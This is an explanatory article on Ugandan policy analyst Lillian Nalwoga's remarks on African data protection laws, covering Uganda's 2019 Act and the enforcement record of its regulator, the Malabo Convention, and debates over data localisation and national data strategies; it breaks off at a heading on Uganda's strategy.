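# Lillian Nalwoga on data protection laws in Africa and their bearing on AI

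## Nalwoga's work and the laws she comments on

Lillian Nalwoga is a Ugandan digital policy analyst at the Collaboration on International ICT Policy for East and Southern Africa (CIPESA), a research and advocacy group in Kampala. She comments on data protection laws, which limit what governments, companies and other bodies may do with information about identifiable people. Most African states now have such a law. Nalwoga complains that a few of them are still struggling to set up the office that would enforce it, and argues that governments also need national strategies for their data. Her argument bears on artificial intelligence because AI systems often learn from personal data and then help make decisions about people. This link is an inference, since she did not discuss AI directly in her fullest recorded remarks.

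A few terms recur in all these laws. Personal data is information that identifies a living person, called the data subject. A data controller is the person or body that decides why and how to process the data, and a data processor handles it on the controller's behalf. A data protection authority is the public office that registers controllers, hears complaints and enforces the law. Uganda's is the Personal Data Protection Office (PDPO).

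### Her career and the record of her views

Nalwoga joined CIPESA in 2007 as a policy officer, according to CIPESA's *Lillian Nalwoga*, an undated staff profile. It lists her as Programme Manager and as president of the Internet Society's Uganda chapter, the local branch of an international non-profit that promotes an open internet. The profile is probably old, since it mentions only seven years' experience and its latest event is a forum she coordinated in 2015. IGF's *Nalwoga, Lilian* is a later profile from the Internet Governance Forum, the United Nations' annual meeting on internet policy. It is also undated, but it includes a post running from 2023 to 2025. It lists her as Programmes Manager at CIPESA and a founding director of the Uganda chapter, and doesn't mention the presidency. "Programmes Manager" is therefore the best-supported current title, and she may well no longer be president.

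Much of her work has been in forums where governments, companies, engineers and campaigners discuss internet policy but cannot make binding rules. She coordinates the Uganda and East African Internet Governance Forums, sat on the UN forum's advisory group from 2012 to 2014, and chaired the African forum's advisory group for the 2023–2025 term. She came closer to rule-making when she served on the technical committee of PRIDA, an African Union programme on digital policy and regulation. She has also consulted for the World Bank, UNESCO and Freedom House, among others.

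Nalwoga has worked more as an organiser and adviser than as an author, and few remarks by her on data protection law are on record. CIPESA publishes on the subject, but its publications do not necessarily reflect her views. For example, Juliet Nanfuka wrote *How CIPESA Is Supporting Harmonised Data Governance in African Countries* (2025), which describes the group's work that year with the African Union and a German-backed programme.

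The fullest source for Nalwoga's own words is Digital Watch's *Open Forum #14 Data Without Borders?* (2024), a transcript and summary of a panel at the Internet Governance Forum on 17 December 2024. She was on the panel with Vincent Olatunji of the Nigeria Data Protection Commission, Souhila Amazouz of the African Union Commission, Thelma Quaye of Smart Africa and the trade consultant Paul Baker. In about five and a half minutes of speaking, Nalwoga argued that laws requiring data to stay inside a country raise the cost of doing business, that some states with data protection laws "are still struggling to have data protection offices set up", and that governments need national data strategies.

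The session transcript looks machine-made and contains errors. It gives CIPESA as "CPSR" and Malabo as "Malibu", repeatedly calls the African Union's data policy framework the "EU" one, and at one point attributes the moderator's words to Amazouz. The number of African countries with data protection laws is also uncertain. Olatunji first says 37, then changes it to 47, with about 17 still to legislate. Nalwoga repeats 47 a few minutes later, with an "I think". But 47 and 17 add up to 64, and the African Union has 55 members. The lower figure is probably right for that date, since 37 and 17 add up to 54, and Amazouz's estimate of two-thirds of countries in the same session also comes to about 37. Nalwoga's 47 is not independent support for the higher figure.

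### Uganda's Data Protection and Privacy Act

Uganda was the first country in East Africa to enact a comprehensive data protection law, as Mukasa recounts in *Lived experience of advocating for data protection in Uganda*. Article 27 of its 1995 constitution already guaranteed privacy, and in the same year Uganda ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which also protects it, according to the Council of Europe's *Status regarding Budapest Convention*. A general right to privacy does not specify what a hospital or a telephone company must do with its records, and Uganda took 24 years to pass a statute on this. The Act received assent on 25 February 2019 and took effect on 3 May 2019. It is now Cap. 97 of the laws of Uganda, as cited in the law firm DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Uganda*.

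Uganda's *Data Protection and Privacy Act, 2019* binds any person, institution or public body that collects, processes, holds or uses personal data within Uganda. Public bodies include the Cabinet, Parliament, the courts and local councils, so the state has no blanket exemption. Section 1, in the 2019 numbering, covers bodies outside Uganda only where the data relates to Ugandan citizens. A Kenyan living in Kampala would seem to fall outside that provision, and would have to show that the foreign body was collecting or using the data inside Uganda. When four Ugandan citizens complained about Google in November 2024, the Personal Data Protection Office (PDPO) took the position that the law applies to organisations handling Ugandan citizens' data wherever those organisations are, as DLA Piper's *Uganda data protection regulator clarifies compliance requirements for offshore entities* (2025)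 reported.

Section 3 contains seven principles. Anyone who handles personal data must:

- be accountable to the data subject for it;
- collect and process it fairly and lawfully;
- keep to what is adequate, relevant and not excessive;
- retain it only for the period that the law authorises or the purpose requires;
- ensure its quality;
- be transparent, and let the data subject participate;
- observe security safeguards.

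Later sections turn these into specific duties. A collector must normally get the data from the person concerned, and must explain beforehand what it is for, who will receive it and how long the collector will keep it (sections 11 and 13). The collector may use the data for another purpose only if that purpose is compatible with the original one (section 17). An organisation that believes an outsider has accessed its data must immediately notify the National Information Technology Authority, Uganda (NITA-U), the state agency under which the Act places the PDPO. NITA-U then decides whether the organisation should notify the people affected (section 23).

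Section 7 forbids anyone to collect or process personal data without the data subject's prior consent, which must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The exceptions are wide, though. Consent is not needed where a law authorises or requires the processing, or where a public body needs the data to perform a public duty. Nor is it needed for national security, criminal investigations, medical purposes, performing a contract with the data subject or meeting a legal obligation. In these cases the data subject also loses the right to object, and section 25 removes the separate right to stop processing that causes substantial damage or distress.

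The effect is clearest in the national identity systems and compulsory SIM card registration that Nanfuka names as sources of massive data collection. Where a statute makes registration compulsory, the first exception applies and the citizen's agreement is not needed. Any remaining protection has to come from the other duties, such as relevance and security, and from whoever enforces them.

Section 9 prohibits processing data on religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinion, sexual life, finances and health, unless the person consents, an employer is exercising a legal right or duty, or a non-profit body is dealing with its own members and contacts. Because the list includes financial information, it has some effect on businesses. It omits ethnicity and biometric data such as fingerprints, a noticeable gap in a country that issues identity numbers. Section 8 requires the consent of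 a parent or guardian to process children's data, unless the processing is necessary to comply with the law or is for research or statistics.

The Act gives data subjects several rights, most with a deadline for the controller to respond. A person may ask a controller whether it holds data about them, what the data is and who has had access to it, and the controller must comply within 30 days (section 24). A person may also demand an end to harmful processing or direct marketing, and the controller has 14 days to agree or give reasons for refusing (sections 25 and 26). People can have inaccurate, excessive or unlawfully obtained data corrected or deleted (section 16), and section 27 covers decisions made solely by automatic means. Anyone who believes that a controller has broken the Act may complain to NITA-U, which must investigate. People who have suffered damage or distress can also sue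 for compensation, but a defendant that proves it took reasonable care is not liable (section 33).

The criminal provisions are narrow, given the size of the penalties. The Act has three main offences: unlawfully obtaining or disclosing personal data held by a controller, collector or processor; unlawfully destroying, concealing or altering personal data; and selling it or offering it for sale. Each carries up to ten years in prison, a fine, or both. The Act sets fines in currency points of 20,000 shillings, so the maximum fine for unlawful disclosure, 240 points, is 4.8 million shillings, well under $2,000. For unlawful destruction, 240 points is the minimum ("not less than"), which may be a drafting slip. When a corporation commits one of these offences, the court may add a fine of up to two percent of its annual gross turnover, which is the significant penalty for a large company.

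None of the three offences clearly covers a company that collects data without consent, keeps it too long or secures it badly. Under the Act itself, the remedies for that conduct are an order from the regulator or a claim in court, so much of the enforcement depends on the regulator.

The 2019 Act left much of its procedure to later regulations. It repeatedly refers to a "prescribed" form or manner for registering as a controller, requesting access, reporting a breach and lodging a complaint, which section 39 leaves the minister to set. The Data Protection and Privacy Regulations followed in 2021, so for well over a year Ugandans had legal rights without the prescribed steps for using them. In December of that year, Global Voices' *Despite updates in legislation organisations in Uganda struggle with data protection* (2021) reported that most Ugandans still could not count on these rights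 in daily life.

### The Malabo Convention

The Malabo Convention, the African Union's treaty on data protection and cyber security, did not oblige Uganda to pass its Act. The convention covers electronic transactions, personal data protection, and cyber security and cybercrime (African Union, 2014). Its data protection chapter has rules on when personal data may be processed, the rights of data subjects, the obligations of controllers, and national institutions. States that join must bring their own laws into line with these rules and set up a data protection authority (Digital Watch, *African Union adopts Malabo Convention*).

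According to its preamble, the convention aims to establish a mechanism in each member state that can combat violations of privacy while "taking into account the prerogatives of States". It defines consent as express, unequivocal, free, specific and informed, which is very close to Uganda's definition, so a country can evidently write much the same law without joining.

The treaty took a long time to arrive. Diplo's *The Malabo Convention* (2024) traces it from a ministerial declaration in 2009 through a first draft in 2011, consultations in 2012 and 2013, and an online petition against it in 2013. The African Union's Assembly adopted it on 27 June 2014. It could not take effect until fifteen states had ratified, and the first, Senegal, did so only in August 2016. Mauritania deposited the fifteenth ratification on 9 May 2023, and Data Protection Africa (2023) correctly expected entry into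 force by 8 June, the date that Digital Policy Alert's *African Union* now records. (Diplo's timeline has 2024, which is a mistake.)

Accounts of the convention often confuse adoption, signature and ratification. The Assembly settles a treaty's wording when it adopts it. A state signals support by signing, but it is bound only once it ratifies or, if it never signed, accedes, which SOAWR's *Protocol Watch*, writing about another African Union treaty, describes as formally accepting to be bound. The government then deposits the ratification or accession document with the African Union Commission. Treaties rest on consent, so a majority of African states cannot legislate for the rest. Uganda joined in adopting the text in 2014, but that vote did not oblige it to follow the convention.

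The African Union (2024) listed 16 ratifications and 21 signatures among its 55 members as of 8 July 2024. Uganda had neither signed nor ratified. Thirteen states, including Nigeria and South Africa, had signed but not ratified.

Later counts of the treaty's ratifications disagree. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #43 African Union Open Forum Advancing Digital Governance and Transformation* (2025), a report of a session in June 2025, gives "14-17" in one place and 17 in another. Fourteen cannot be right, because the treaty was already in force and needed fifteen ratifications to get there. The same report lists Ghana among the major economies that had not joined, but the African Union's list shows that Ghana ratified on 13 May 2019 and deposited the instrument three weeks later. Chatham House's *The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention* (2025) still gave 16 in October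 2025. A campaign page, Youth Democracy Cohort's *The Malabo Convention*, gives 20 as of 2026 but doesn't name the new countries. Twenty is possible, but 16 is the most recent count that comes with a list of countries.

Chatham House says few countries have ratified the convention because it covers three subjects in one treaty. African countries have generally passed their cybersecurity and data protection laws separately, and they define cybercrime differently and apply different standards of evidence, so a government that accepts the privacy chapter may still object to the rest. Another difficulty is the convention's age. EU Cyber Direct's *Africa's cybersecurity treaty enters into force* notes that it was drafted in 2011. Critics cited by Youth Democracy Cohort add that the convention does not define a personal data breach, has no mechanism for monitoring states' compliance, and does not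 require transparency about algorithms.

The Ugandan group Unwanted Witness has urged its government to sign and ratify the Malabo convention, according to Nile Post's *Government asked to “urgently” ratify Malabo convention on cyber security*. In October 2025 Janet Ramatoulie Sallah-Njie, vice-chair of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, made the same appeal to all African states, allAfrica's *Gambia* reported. She argued that the convention provides a legal framework for protecting personal data and curbing unchecked surveillance.

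Fundi Skweyiya-Gushu is less enthusiastic about treaties in allAfrica's *Africa's Cybersecurity Gap Is Not a Treaty Problem* (2026), arguing that they are necessary but cannot by themselves make institutions cooperate. The article cites a 2025 police operation in which 18 African countries and the United Kingdom made 1,209 arrests by working through established channels. This example concerns cybercrime, so it applies to privacy regulators only by analogy.

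On the 2024 panel, Nalwoga said the data protection offices that seemed most active to her were those of Ghana, South Africa, Uganda and, more recently, Kenya. She did not mention the convention, which only Ghana among them had ratified by July 2024. South Africa had signed it, and Kenya and Uganda had done neither. Four countries named off the cuff are a small sample, but they give little support to the idea that a state must ratify the convention before its office starts to work.

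## Why laws on paper are not enforced

Nalwoga spent most of her time on the 2024 panel on laws that keep data inside a country, but she also made a shorter point about institutions: a few African countries had data protection laws and were still having trouble setting up the offices to apply them. She made a broader version of the point about her own country on 30 April 2025, at the launch of an internet governance forum for Uganda's parliament. Uganda had robust policies but "room for sharper implementation", as PC Tech Magazine's *ISOC Launch the Uganda Parliamentary Internet Governance Forum to Bridge Digital Advocacy* (2025) reported. She was speaking of internet policy in general, so the remark is only indirect evidence of what she thinks of the data protection office. (The same article names Joshua Mpairwe as president of the Internet Society's Uganda chapter, so she no longer holds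 that post.)

Figures from the panel support her. According to the Digital Watch transcript, Souhila Amazouz of the African Union Commission said that two thirds of African countries had data protection laws but fewer than half had an authority, and that some authorities were not yet operating. The African Union has 55 member states, so about 37 had laws and at most 27 had authorities. At least ten therefore had a law but no dedicated office to enforce it, so "a few" is an understatement. These numbers are rough and date from December 2024. About 17 states were then still considering a law, so the number with laws has probably risen since.

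Uganda is a good test of Nalwoga's argument because she considered its office one of the four most active on the continent. If that office has trouble enforcing the law, the less active ones are unlikely to be doing better.

### An office inside a government agency

Uganda, too, had a law before it had an office to enforce it. The Act took effect in May 2019, but the PDPO started work only in August 2021, according to the United Nations Capital Development Fund (UNCDF). In the meantime, NITA-U handled complaints itself.

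UNCDF describes the PDPO as an independent office under NITA-U, which is nearly contradictory. Before the law passed, Unwanted Witness' *Submission of Comments on the Data Protection and Privacy Bill 2015* (2018) objected that NITA-U could not be an independent authority because the minister for information and communication technology (ICT) supervises it. Parliament kept the arrangement. *Protection of personal data*, a study in Makerere University's repository, recommends making the PDPO a separate authority.

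NITA-U also has a commercial interest. Its *Ministerial Policy Statement FY 2026/27* projects 122.6 billion shillings of income from selling IT services to government bodies, and records over 42 million transactions on its government data-sharing platform in 2023/24. NITA-U, the PDPO's parent agency, therefore runs systems that the PDPO ought to inspect and earns money from ministries that the PDPO might have to investigate. This gives officials a reason to be lenient with the government, though it doesn't show that anyone has interfered in a case.

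The office also has little money. The draft budget in the same statement allocates it 530 million shillings, roughly $140,000, out of 345.6 billion for NITA-U. Most of that total is foreign-financed infrastructure, so it is fairer to compare the office's allocation with the 48.4 billion that comes from the Ugandan government, of which the PDPO gets about 1.1 percent. The office's salaries may come under another heading.

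The staffing table lists six data protection posts (a director, three officers and two investigation specialists), all as vacant. It can't be complete, since Baker Birikujja speaks publicly as the office's director and somebody is registering thousands of organisations. Perhaps the staff are on secondment or on contracts that the table omits. New Vision's *Table data privacy law to address Artificial Intelligence* reported that Thomas Tayebwa, then deputy speaker of Parliament, urged the ICT minister to lobby for more money for the office.

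### Registration and complaints

Enforcement starts with the register. Organisations that collect or process personal data must register with the PDPO, renew every year and file a compliance report by 30 September, as the law firm AF Mpanga explains in *Compliance with registration and annual compliance report*. The register grew from just over 345 entries at one point in 2022 (*Data Protection and Privacy Portal Launched*) to 3,623 by September 2024 (PDPO, *The State of Data Protection in Uganda*, 2024) and 9,854 around the end of 2025 (NITA-U's statement).

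In August 2026 Birikujja said that about 14,000 organisations had registered and more than 500,000 were handling personal data without registering, according to Eagle Online's *Over 500,000 Ugandan firms collect personal data without registration* (2026). On those numbers, fewer than 3 percent have complied. But NITA-U's statement gives a share of 15 percent for 2023/24, when the register could have held only about 3,600 names, which implies a total of about 24,000 organisations. The two official estimates of the total differ by a factor of about twenty, so any compliance percentage based on them is close to a guess.

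Failing to register is a crime. There are perhaps half a million offenders, and the PDPO's tiny staff can pursue only a few of them, so the law's effect depends heavily on how the office chooses its cases.

Anyone who believes an organisation has misused their data can complain to the PDPO, which has 30 days under the 2021 Regulations to resolve the complaint. The complaint against Google took more than eight months. Four activists complained on 8 November 2024 that the company had never registered and was unlawfully sending Ugandans' data abroad. *Activists sue Data Protection Office, Google over alleged Data Violations* (Matovu, 2025) reports that the PDPO held a hearing without Google within two weeks and acknowledged that the company was unregistered. In February the PDPO told the activists that it was seeking an amicable settlement and would report back in two weeks, but it did not.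 They petitioned the Attorney General in April, and on 22 May they asked the High Court to compel a decision. The PDPO ruled on 18 July. The lawsuit probably sped up the ruling, though the only evidence is the timing.

The office's general record on complaints looks worse, if NITA-U's figures can be read literally. According to the statement, the PDPO resolved 6 percent of data privacy violations in 2023/24, and the target for 2026/27 is 5 percent. The target is lower than the starting figure, which may be a mistake, or the indicator may measure something else.

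### Investigations and orders

When the regulator does investigate, it can find out in some detail what went wrong. CIPESA's *Data Collection and Surveillance by Businesses and Their Effects on Digital Rights* (2025) describes two cases. In the earlier one, which began in 2020, NITA-U found that the ride-hailing app SafeBoda had passed users' data to CleverTap, an analytics company, without their informed consent. SafeBoda cooperated and improved its privacy policy during the investigation. NITA-U imposed no penalty and gave it four months to correct the remaining faults.

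The other case was a security breach at the Uganda Securities Exchange in June 2022. A firewall change left a port open for 12 days, exposing investors' names, passwords and bank details. Neither the exchange nor its technology contractor, Soft Edge Uganda, had been checking whether their safeguards worked. Soft Edge had not registered with the PDPO and did not do so even after the investigation began. The PDPO announced its findings in July 2023. It gave both organisations three months to fix the problems, recommended that the exchange discipline the staff responsible, and said it had begun enforcement action.

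In its Google decision, the PDPO found that the company had broken the rules on registration and on transferring personal data abroad. It gave Google 30 days to register and to document its legal basis for the transfers. In *Ugandan Regulator Finds Google in Breach of Country's Data Protection Law*, an article for CIPESA, Wanyama (2025) argued that the orders would be hard to enforce. The PDPO makes only declaratory orders, which state that someone has broken the law but do not bind them to act. Unlike the authorities in Kenya and Tanzania, it cannot impose administrative fines.

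HapaKenya's *Google commits to comply with Uganda's data protection law after court case* (2025) is more optimistic. It calls the ruling binding and reports that Google withdrew its appeal on 5 November 2025 and committed to complying. This is a success for a small regulator, but it doesn't show that Wanyama was wrong about the office's powers. Google withdrew after the ICT minister intervened, and a complaint about a local clinic is unlikely to get that kind of help. The ministerial supervision that Unwanted Witness objected to may also have helped the complainants here, which complicates the argument about independence.

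### Prosecution and compensation

The PDPO cannot fine anyone itself, so punishment requires a criminal case, which it pursues with the police and the public prosecutor. The first conviction under the Act came on 10 July 2025, more than six years after the law took effect. The man convicted was Ronald Mugulusi, the director of Nano Loans Microfinance, which ran a lending app called Quickloan. When a borrower failed to repay 60,000 shillings, Mugulusi made and circulated a WhatsApp video with the borrower's photograph, name and contact details, and threatened to expose him on TikTok, according to LEX Africa's *Uganda's First Data Protection Conviction* (2025). Mugulusi was charged with operating without registration and processing personal data without consent. The Act's three main offences do not clearly cover processing without consent, so the failure to register may have made the case easier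 to bring.

The court fined him 300,000 shillings, or about $80. TND News' *The hidden data heist* (2026) argued that this signalled impunity. Later fines were smaller. In May 2026, under a plea bargain, a court fined three agents of the online lender Easy Pesa 120,000 shillings each for obtaining and disclosing data from a client's identity card, according to Odeng's *Mobile money agents sentenced over client personal data breach* (2026). Each fine was a fortieth of the maximum for the offence. (The article dates the sentence to May 2025, but the offence took place in July 2025.) In June 2026 another loan agent was fined 100,000 shillings, according to Uganda Online's *Businesswoman Fined in Kampala for Mobile Loan Data Breach* (2026).

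These cases show that an ordinary borrower's complaint can end in a conviction, which was not true before 2025, but they probably do not deter many lenders. Given a fine of this size and a small chance of prosecution, a company might reasonably conclude that breaking the law is cheaper than registering. A conviction can also lead to prison, which may worry individual agents more than it worries their employers.

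A victim who wants compensation must file a separate lawsuit. Wanyama notes that the PDPO cannot award compensation and could only recommend that the four Google complainants go to court. Those complainants were activists with legal knowledge and a public cause. For someone who borrowed 60,000 shillings, suing is unlikely to be worth the trouble.

### The state as data collector

The state is probably Uganda's largest collector of personal data, yet its Electoral Commission registered with the PDPO only on 21 January 2026, after that month's general election. Unwanted Witness' *Uneven Enforcement of Data Protection Laws Puts Data Subjects' Rights at Risk* (2026) used field observers, researchers and legal analysts to assess the commission, the parties and the PDPO against the Act. For the election, the commission acquired 109,142 devices to check voters' identities biometrically and drew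 heavily on the national identity database to update the voter register. No political party registered with the PDPO during the electoral cycle, although campaigns sent bulk text messages and targeted voters on social media.

The group also found no public impact assessment, a written study of the biometric system's risks to the people whose data it handles. The commission may have done one privately, so this finding is weaker than the one about registration, which is based on a date. Some of the criticism applies to the PDPO, which had not published the list of high-risk processing that the Regulations require. The PDPO could draw up this list with some work, but without a large budget or new powers.

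Meanwhile the authorities were using the Act against a critic. Police arrested the human rights defender Sarah Bireete on 30 December 2025, and on 2 January prosecutors charged her with unlawfully obtaining or disclosing personal data, according to the UN Special Rapporteur on Human Rights Defenders' *Uganda*. They alleged that she had taken data from the Electoral Commission's national voter register. Eagle Online's *Buganda Road Court grants bail to Sarah Bireete* (2026) reported that a magistrate later granted her bail. Whether or not the charge has merit, the commission, which had been processing millions of voters' records, was itself unregistered on the day she appeared in court, and that is also an offence.

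Unwanted Witness calls this selective enforcement. The cases fit this description, since the people convicted were a small lender's director and a few loan agents, while the state body faced no reported prosecution. But there are too few cases to prove a policy, and loan agents are easier to prosecute than an electoral commission in any country. Still, an office under a ministry is in a poor position to dispel the suspicion that it spares state bodies.

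### How well companies comply

Evidence on private companies is thinner. Unwanted Witness compared 48 companies in Uganda, Kenya, Mauritius and Zimbabwe between January and September 2023. Kenya had the highest country score, 47.3 percent, and Zimbabwe the lowest, 23.1 percent (Kazibwe 2024, *Uganda still below average in personal data protection*). The article doesn't give Uganda's score, but it must lie between those two. By sector, e-commerce scored 50.1 percent, digital lending 44.9, telecoms and financial services 39.7 each, and online betting 33.8. E-government scored only 11.1 percent, which agrees with the election findings.

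The survey covered 48 companies across four countries and six sectors, an average of two per sector in each country, so one unusual company could change a score considerably. Unwanted Witness's head of legal also complained that some firms copy their privacy policies from others. If the survey gave credit for having a policy, it may have overstated how well those firms treat data. Unwanted Witness also advertises a 2024 scorecard, which may be this one, released in February 2024, or a later edition.

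CIPESA's business study used 35 interviews and six focus groups in six districts, with interviewees chosen for their knowledge of the subject. Of those surveyed, 93 percent said that businesses did not adequately tell people how they used their data, yet 64 percent thought that businesses took enough precautions against misuse of biometric data. The percentages should not carry much weight, since splits of 93 to 7 and 64 to 36 are what fourteen people could produce. The study is more useful for its explanations. Respondents described enforcement as weak and sporadic, and blamed a shortage of resources for auditing businesses. Small firms often did not understand the law or lacked the equipment to comply with it. (The cover says April 2025, but the text cites articles from October of that year and describes the Quickloan case as ongoing, three months after the conviction.)

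### Whether the law needs changing

Birikujja gives a more favourable account of his office's first four years in Business Times Uganda's *When Privacy Found a Voice*. In that time it held over 500 awareness sessions, carried out more than 50 audits and inspections, registered 8,770 organisations and won its first conviction. He identifies limited awareness as the main obstacle, and there is some support for this. Citing a 2022 survey, the PDPO said that only 10 percent of people handling personal data had specialised training, according to allAfrica's *Uganda Warns of Severe Data Protection Skills Shortage As Digital Transformation Accelerates* (2025). But the office has put far more effort into teaching the law than into checking whether organisations follow it. Fifty audits is about one for every 175 registered organisations, and unregistered ones are presumably the greater worry.

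Critics disagree about the remedy. Kigozi (2026), the head of legal at Unwanted Witness, argues that Uganda has the law it needs but failed to implement it in the election. Wanyama wants Parliament to amend the Act so that the PDPO can impose fines. Kenya, whose law also dates from 2019 and whose authority can impose fines, led the 2023 scorecard, which gives Wanyama's proposal some support. But Kenya has also had a commissioner since November 2020 and now has three deputies, including one for complaints and investigations (Office of the Data Protection Commissioner, *Annual Report and Financial Statements for the year ended June 30, 2025*), so better staffing could explain the difference just as well.

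Kigozi's argument fits the Electoral Commission, which ignored a duty that already carried a criminal penalty. It fits the Google complainants less well, because they won a ruling from an office that could not fine the company or compensate them.

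## Data localisation and national data strategies

On the December 2024 panel, Nalwoga mainly criticised data localisation, meaning legal requirements to store or process data inside a country. She said that many African countries were putting such requirements into their data protection laws. She wanted governments to adopt national data strategies instead, which would set out which data needs to stay in the country.

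### Costs and trade

Her first objection was cost. If Rwanda and Uganda each want their data hosted locally, a company serving both countries has to pay for storage twice. The telecoms group MTN ran its Rwandan business from a data centre in Uganda, and in May 2017 Rwanda's utilities regulator faulted it for failing to move the centre. The regulator fined MTN Rwanda 7.03 billion francs, about $8.2 million, according to CIPESA's November 2022 brief *Which Way for Data Localisation in Africa*, which appears to be the study Nalwoga cited on the panel.

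Thelma Quaye of Smart Africa, an alliance of 41 African states, supported her on this point. Smart Africa had toured its members to look at their data infrastructure, and Quaye said that every government was trying to build a data centre and that these centres had very low utilisation, according to the Digital Watch transcript. In *Data Localization*, a paper for the Center for Global Development, Medine argues that the burden may be greatest on smaller economies, because localisation limits their access to international cloud services. Paul Baker, the trade consultant on the panel, added that storage earns little. Most of the money is in the analytical tools that run on top of it, so a country could pay for a data centre and still miss out on most of the profit.

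Nalwoga's second objection was that localisation stops data from flowing between neighbouring countries. This matters for the African Continental Free Trade Area, an agreement to lower trade barriers across the continent. Quaye said that data protection laws directly contradict it. But a participant who had studied Nigeria, Senegal and Mozambique said that many governments still work manually or on outdated systems, so there is little demand for sharing data across borders. Repealing localisation rules might therefore change less than the panel hoped, at least for government data.

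### The privacy argument

Nalwoga also said that localisation undermines privacy. She didn't explain how, but went straight on to countries whose data protection offices barely function. She may have meant that local storage is riskier where the regulator is weak.

CIPESA's brief explains that a security agency may have to go through a foreign government or company to get data held abroad, but can demand or seize data held locally. In July 2018 agents of Uganda's Internal Security Organisation stormed MTN Uganda's data centre without a warrant or court order and reportedly accessed call records. Uganda did not yet have its data protection law or an office to enforce it.

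The raid shows how easily agents can access local servers. It is weaker evidence against localisation rules, since MTN may well have kept its Ugandan customers' data in Uganda without a rule requiring it. The raid also gives Rwanda an argument for localisation, because any Rwandan records still in that centre would have been exposed to Ugandan agents at a time when the two governments were accusing each other of supporting their enemies. Storing data abroad protects people from their own government but exposes them to the host country's. According to the brief, there is little evidence on how local hosting affects privacy.

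### The rules in Rwanda and Uganda

Nalwoga gave Rwanda's data protection law as an example of one with a localisation clause. The 2021 law does make local storage the default. A controller or processor may store personal data abroad only with a certificate from the supervisory authority authorising it. The fine against MTN came under an older and stricter rule, a 2016 telecoms regulation that banned companies from transferring, storing or processing subscribers' information outside Rwanda.

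Uganda's Act has no such default. Under section 19, a controller or processor based in Uganda may store or process personal data abroad if the destination country protects it at least as well as the Act does, or if the data subject consents. A Ugandan clinic that uses a cloud provider in Ireland must be able to show that it meets one of these conditions, while a Rwandan clinic needs a certificate first. However, CIPESA lists Uganda among the countries whose financial services laws add restrictions.

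According to the brief, most African countries allow data exports under certain conditions. But the brief discusses these conditions under localisation, so its long list of countries probably overstates how many require local storage. Zambia is one country that does, for sensitive personal data.

### What the other panellists wanted

Vincent Olatunji, who heads Nigeria's data protection commission, said that full localisation is impossible because anyone who buys from a company in America, Europe or Asia sends it personal data. He wanted governments to decide which categories of data they must keep at home and which they must share, with the African Union taking the lead so that national laws would match.

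Quaye proposed a more detailed scheme, which would sort data by how far it may travel (within the country, the region or the continent) and by whether it is confidential, private or public. Critical confidential data would stay in the country, and other data could move around Africa to support trade. Smart Africa therefore favours localisation on a continental scale, with several countries sharing data centres through cloud technology. This would reduce the duplication that Nalwoga complained of, but it requires governments to trust one another with their data, and the MTN raid gives them reason to hesitate.

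Baker preferred mutual recognition, in which countries accept each other's data protection laws as equivalent and let data pass between them. He had given technical support to the African Union's guidelines on data in digital trade agreements. He gave the example of having to send his passport details to Germany to attend the conference. Mutual recognition is still limited in Africa. According to CIPESA's brief, Morocco's 2015 list of 32 countries with adequate protection included no African country, and Tunisia's 2018 list of 49 included only five. Mutual recognition also depends on enforcement, since a government has little reason to trust a neighbour's law if nobody applies it.

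Souhila Amazouz of the African Union Commission pointed out that a national data centre does not prevent data from crossing borders if the policies allow it. Nalwoga's argument did not separate national data centres from legal requirements to keep data in the country, but much of the harm she described comes from the legal requirements and would not follow from a data centre alone.

### Platforms owned elsewhere

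Levi Siansege of the Internet Society's Zambia chapter argued for data sovereignty from the audience, saying that most of the platforms to which Africans send their data are neither owned nor hosted in Africa. He asked how the continent could host more of its own data without reducing access, and how it could develop its own platforms. The concern was still current in November 2026, when Arnold Kavaarpuo, the head of Ghana's Data Protection Commission, called on African countries to take control of their data, according to Graphic Online's *Ghana must protect its data sovereignty* (2026).

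Nalwoga said she was not responding to any particular question, and her position only partly answers Siansege. She wanted countries to treat data as a national asset and to find private investment, which might help local companies grow. But she didn't say how African platforms would compete with foreign ones. Baker said more bluntly that businesses should use Amazon or eBay if those give them the best access to foreign markets.

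Localisation does not solve Siansege's problem either, because a foreign company can rent a server in Kampala and still decide what happens to the data on it. The policy brief *Digital Sovereignty in Africa* (2024) warns governments against confusing sovereignty with localisation, though it favours keeping sensitive government data, such as electoral information, within the country. The PDPO's ruling against Google suggests another route, since the office asserted that Ugandan law applied to a foreign company without requiring it to move its servers.

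### Nalwoga's proposal

In her closing remarks, Nalwoga said that countries needed to be "very intentional" and that data protection laws were not enough without national data strategies. A strategy would first sort data into categories. The government could then decide which data to keep in the country and how to protect it, which kinds could support innovation or bring in income, and where to invest. The government would also have to seek funding from companies and partners such as the World Bank and the German development agency GIZ.

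Nalwoga therefore accepts some local storage, but she objects to governments requiring it before they work out what they need it for. The weakness of her approach is that each country would classify its own data. If Uganda treats health records as confidential and Kenya does not, a hospital group working in both must still follow two sets of rules. Olatunji's suggestion that the African Union should lead would deal with this better, provided that governments followed it.

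### The AU Data Policy Framework

The African Union already has guidance of this kind in the AU Data Policy Framework, which its Executive Council endorsed in February 2022. The framework covers all kinds of data and aims to let data flow across borders as freely as possible while countries share the benefits fairly and keep their power to regulate. One of its six parts deals with defining and categorising data, according to IAPP's *AU Data Policy Framework contains 'nuanced views' of data sovereignty, localization* (2023). The framework also treats sovereignty and localisation as separate matters. Future of Privacy Forum's *The African Union's Data Policy Framework* explains that the framework discourages broad localisation requirements but accepts localisation for certain categories of data. This is close to Nalwoga's position.

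The framework is not binding. CIPESA's *Five Takeaways From the 2022 African Union Data Policy Framework* (2022), written mainly by the data researcher Bernard Sabiti, welcomes it as a reference for governments but predicts difficulty in implementing it. African institutions have been trying to harmonise official statistics since 1990 but have been short of money, skilled staff and political support. Sabiti thinks joining up separate data systems will probably be the hardest part. Uganda's IT authority, NITA-U, had tried to persuade ministries to move their systems into a single repository, with little success, and neighbouring states have even less reason to cooperate. Some governments also shut down the internet during elections or use cybercrime laws against critics, and may not want the openness the framework recommends.

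*African Union's data policy framework and data protection in Africa* assesses the framework more harshly. It finds that the framework adds little to the protection of privacy and predicts that states will ignore it, as they ignored the Malabo Convention. The prediction looks too strong, because several governments have since used the framework to draft policies, though this doesn't show that those policies protect anyone's privacy.

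### Uganda's strategy

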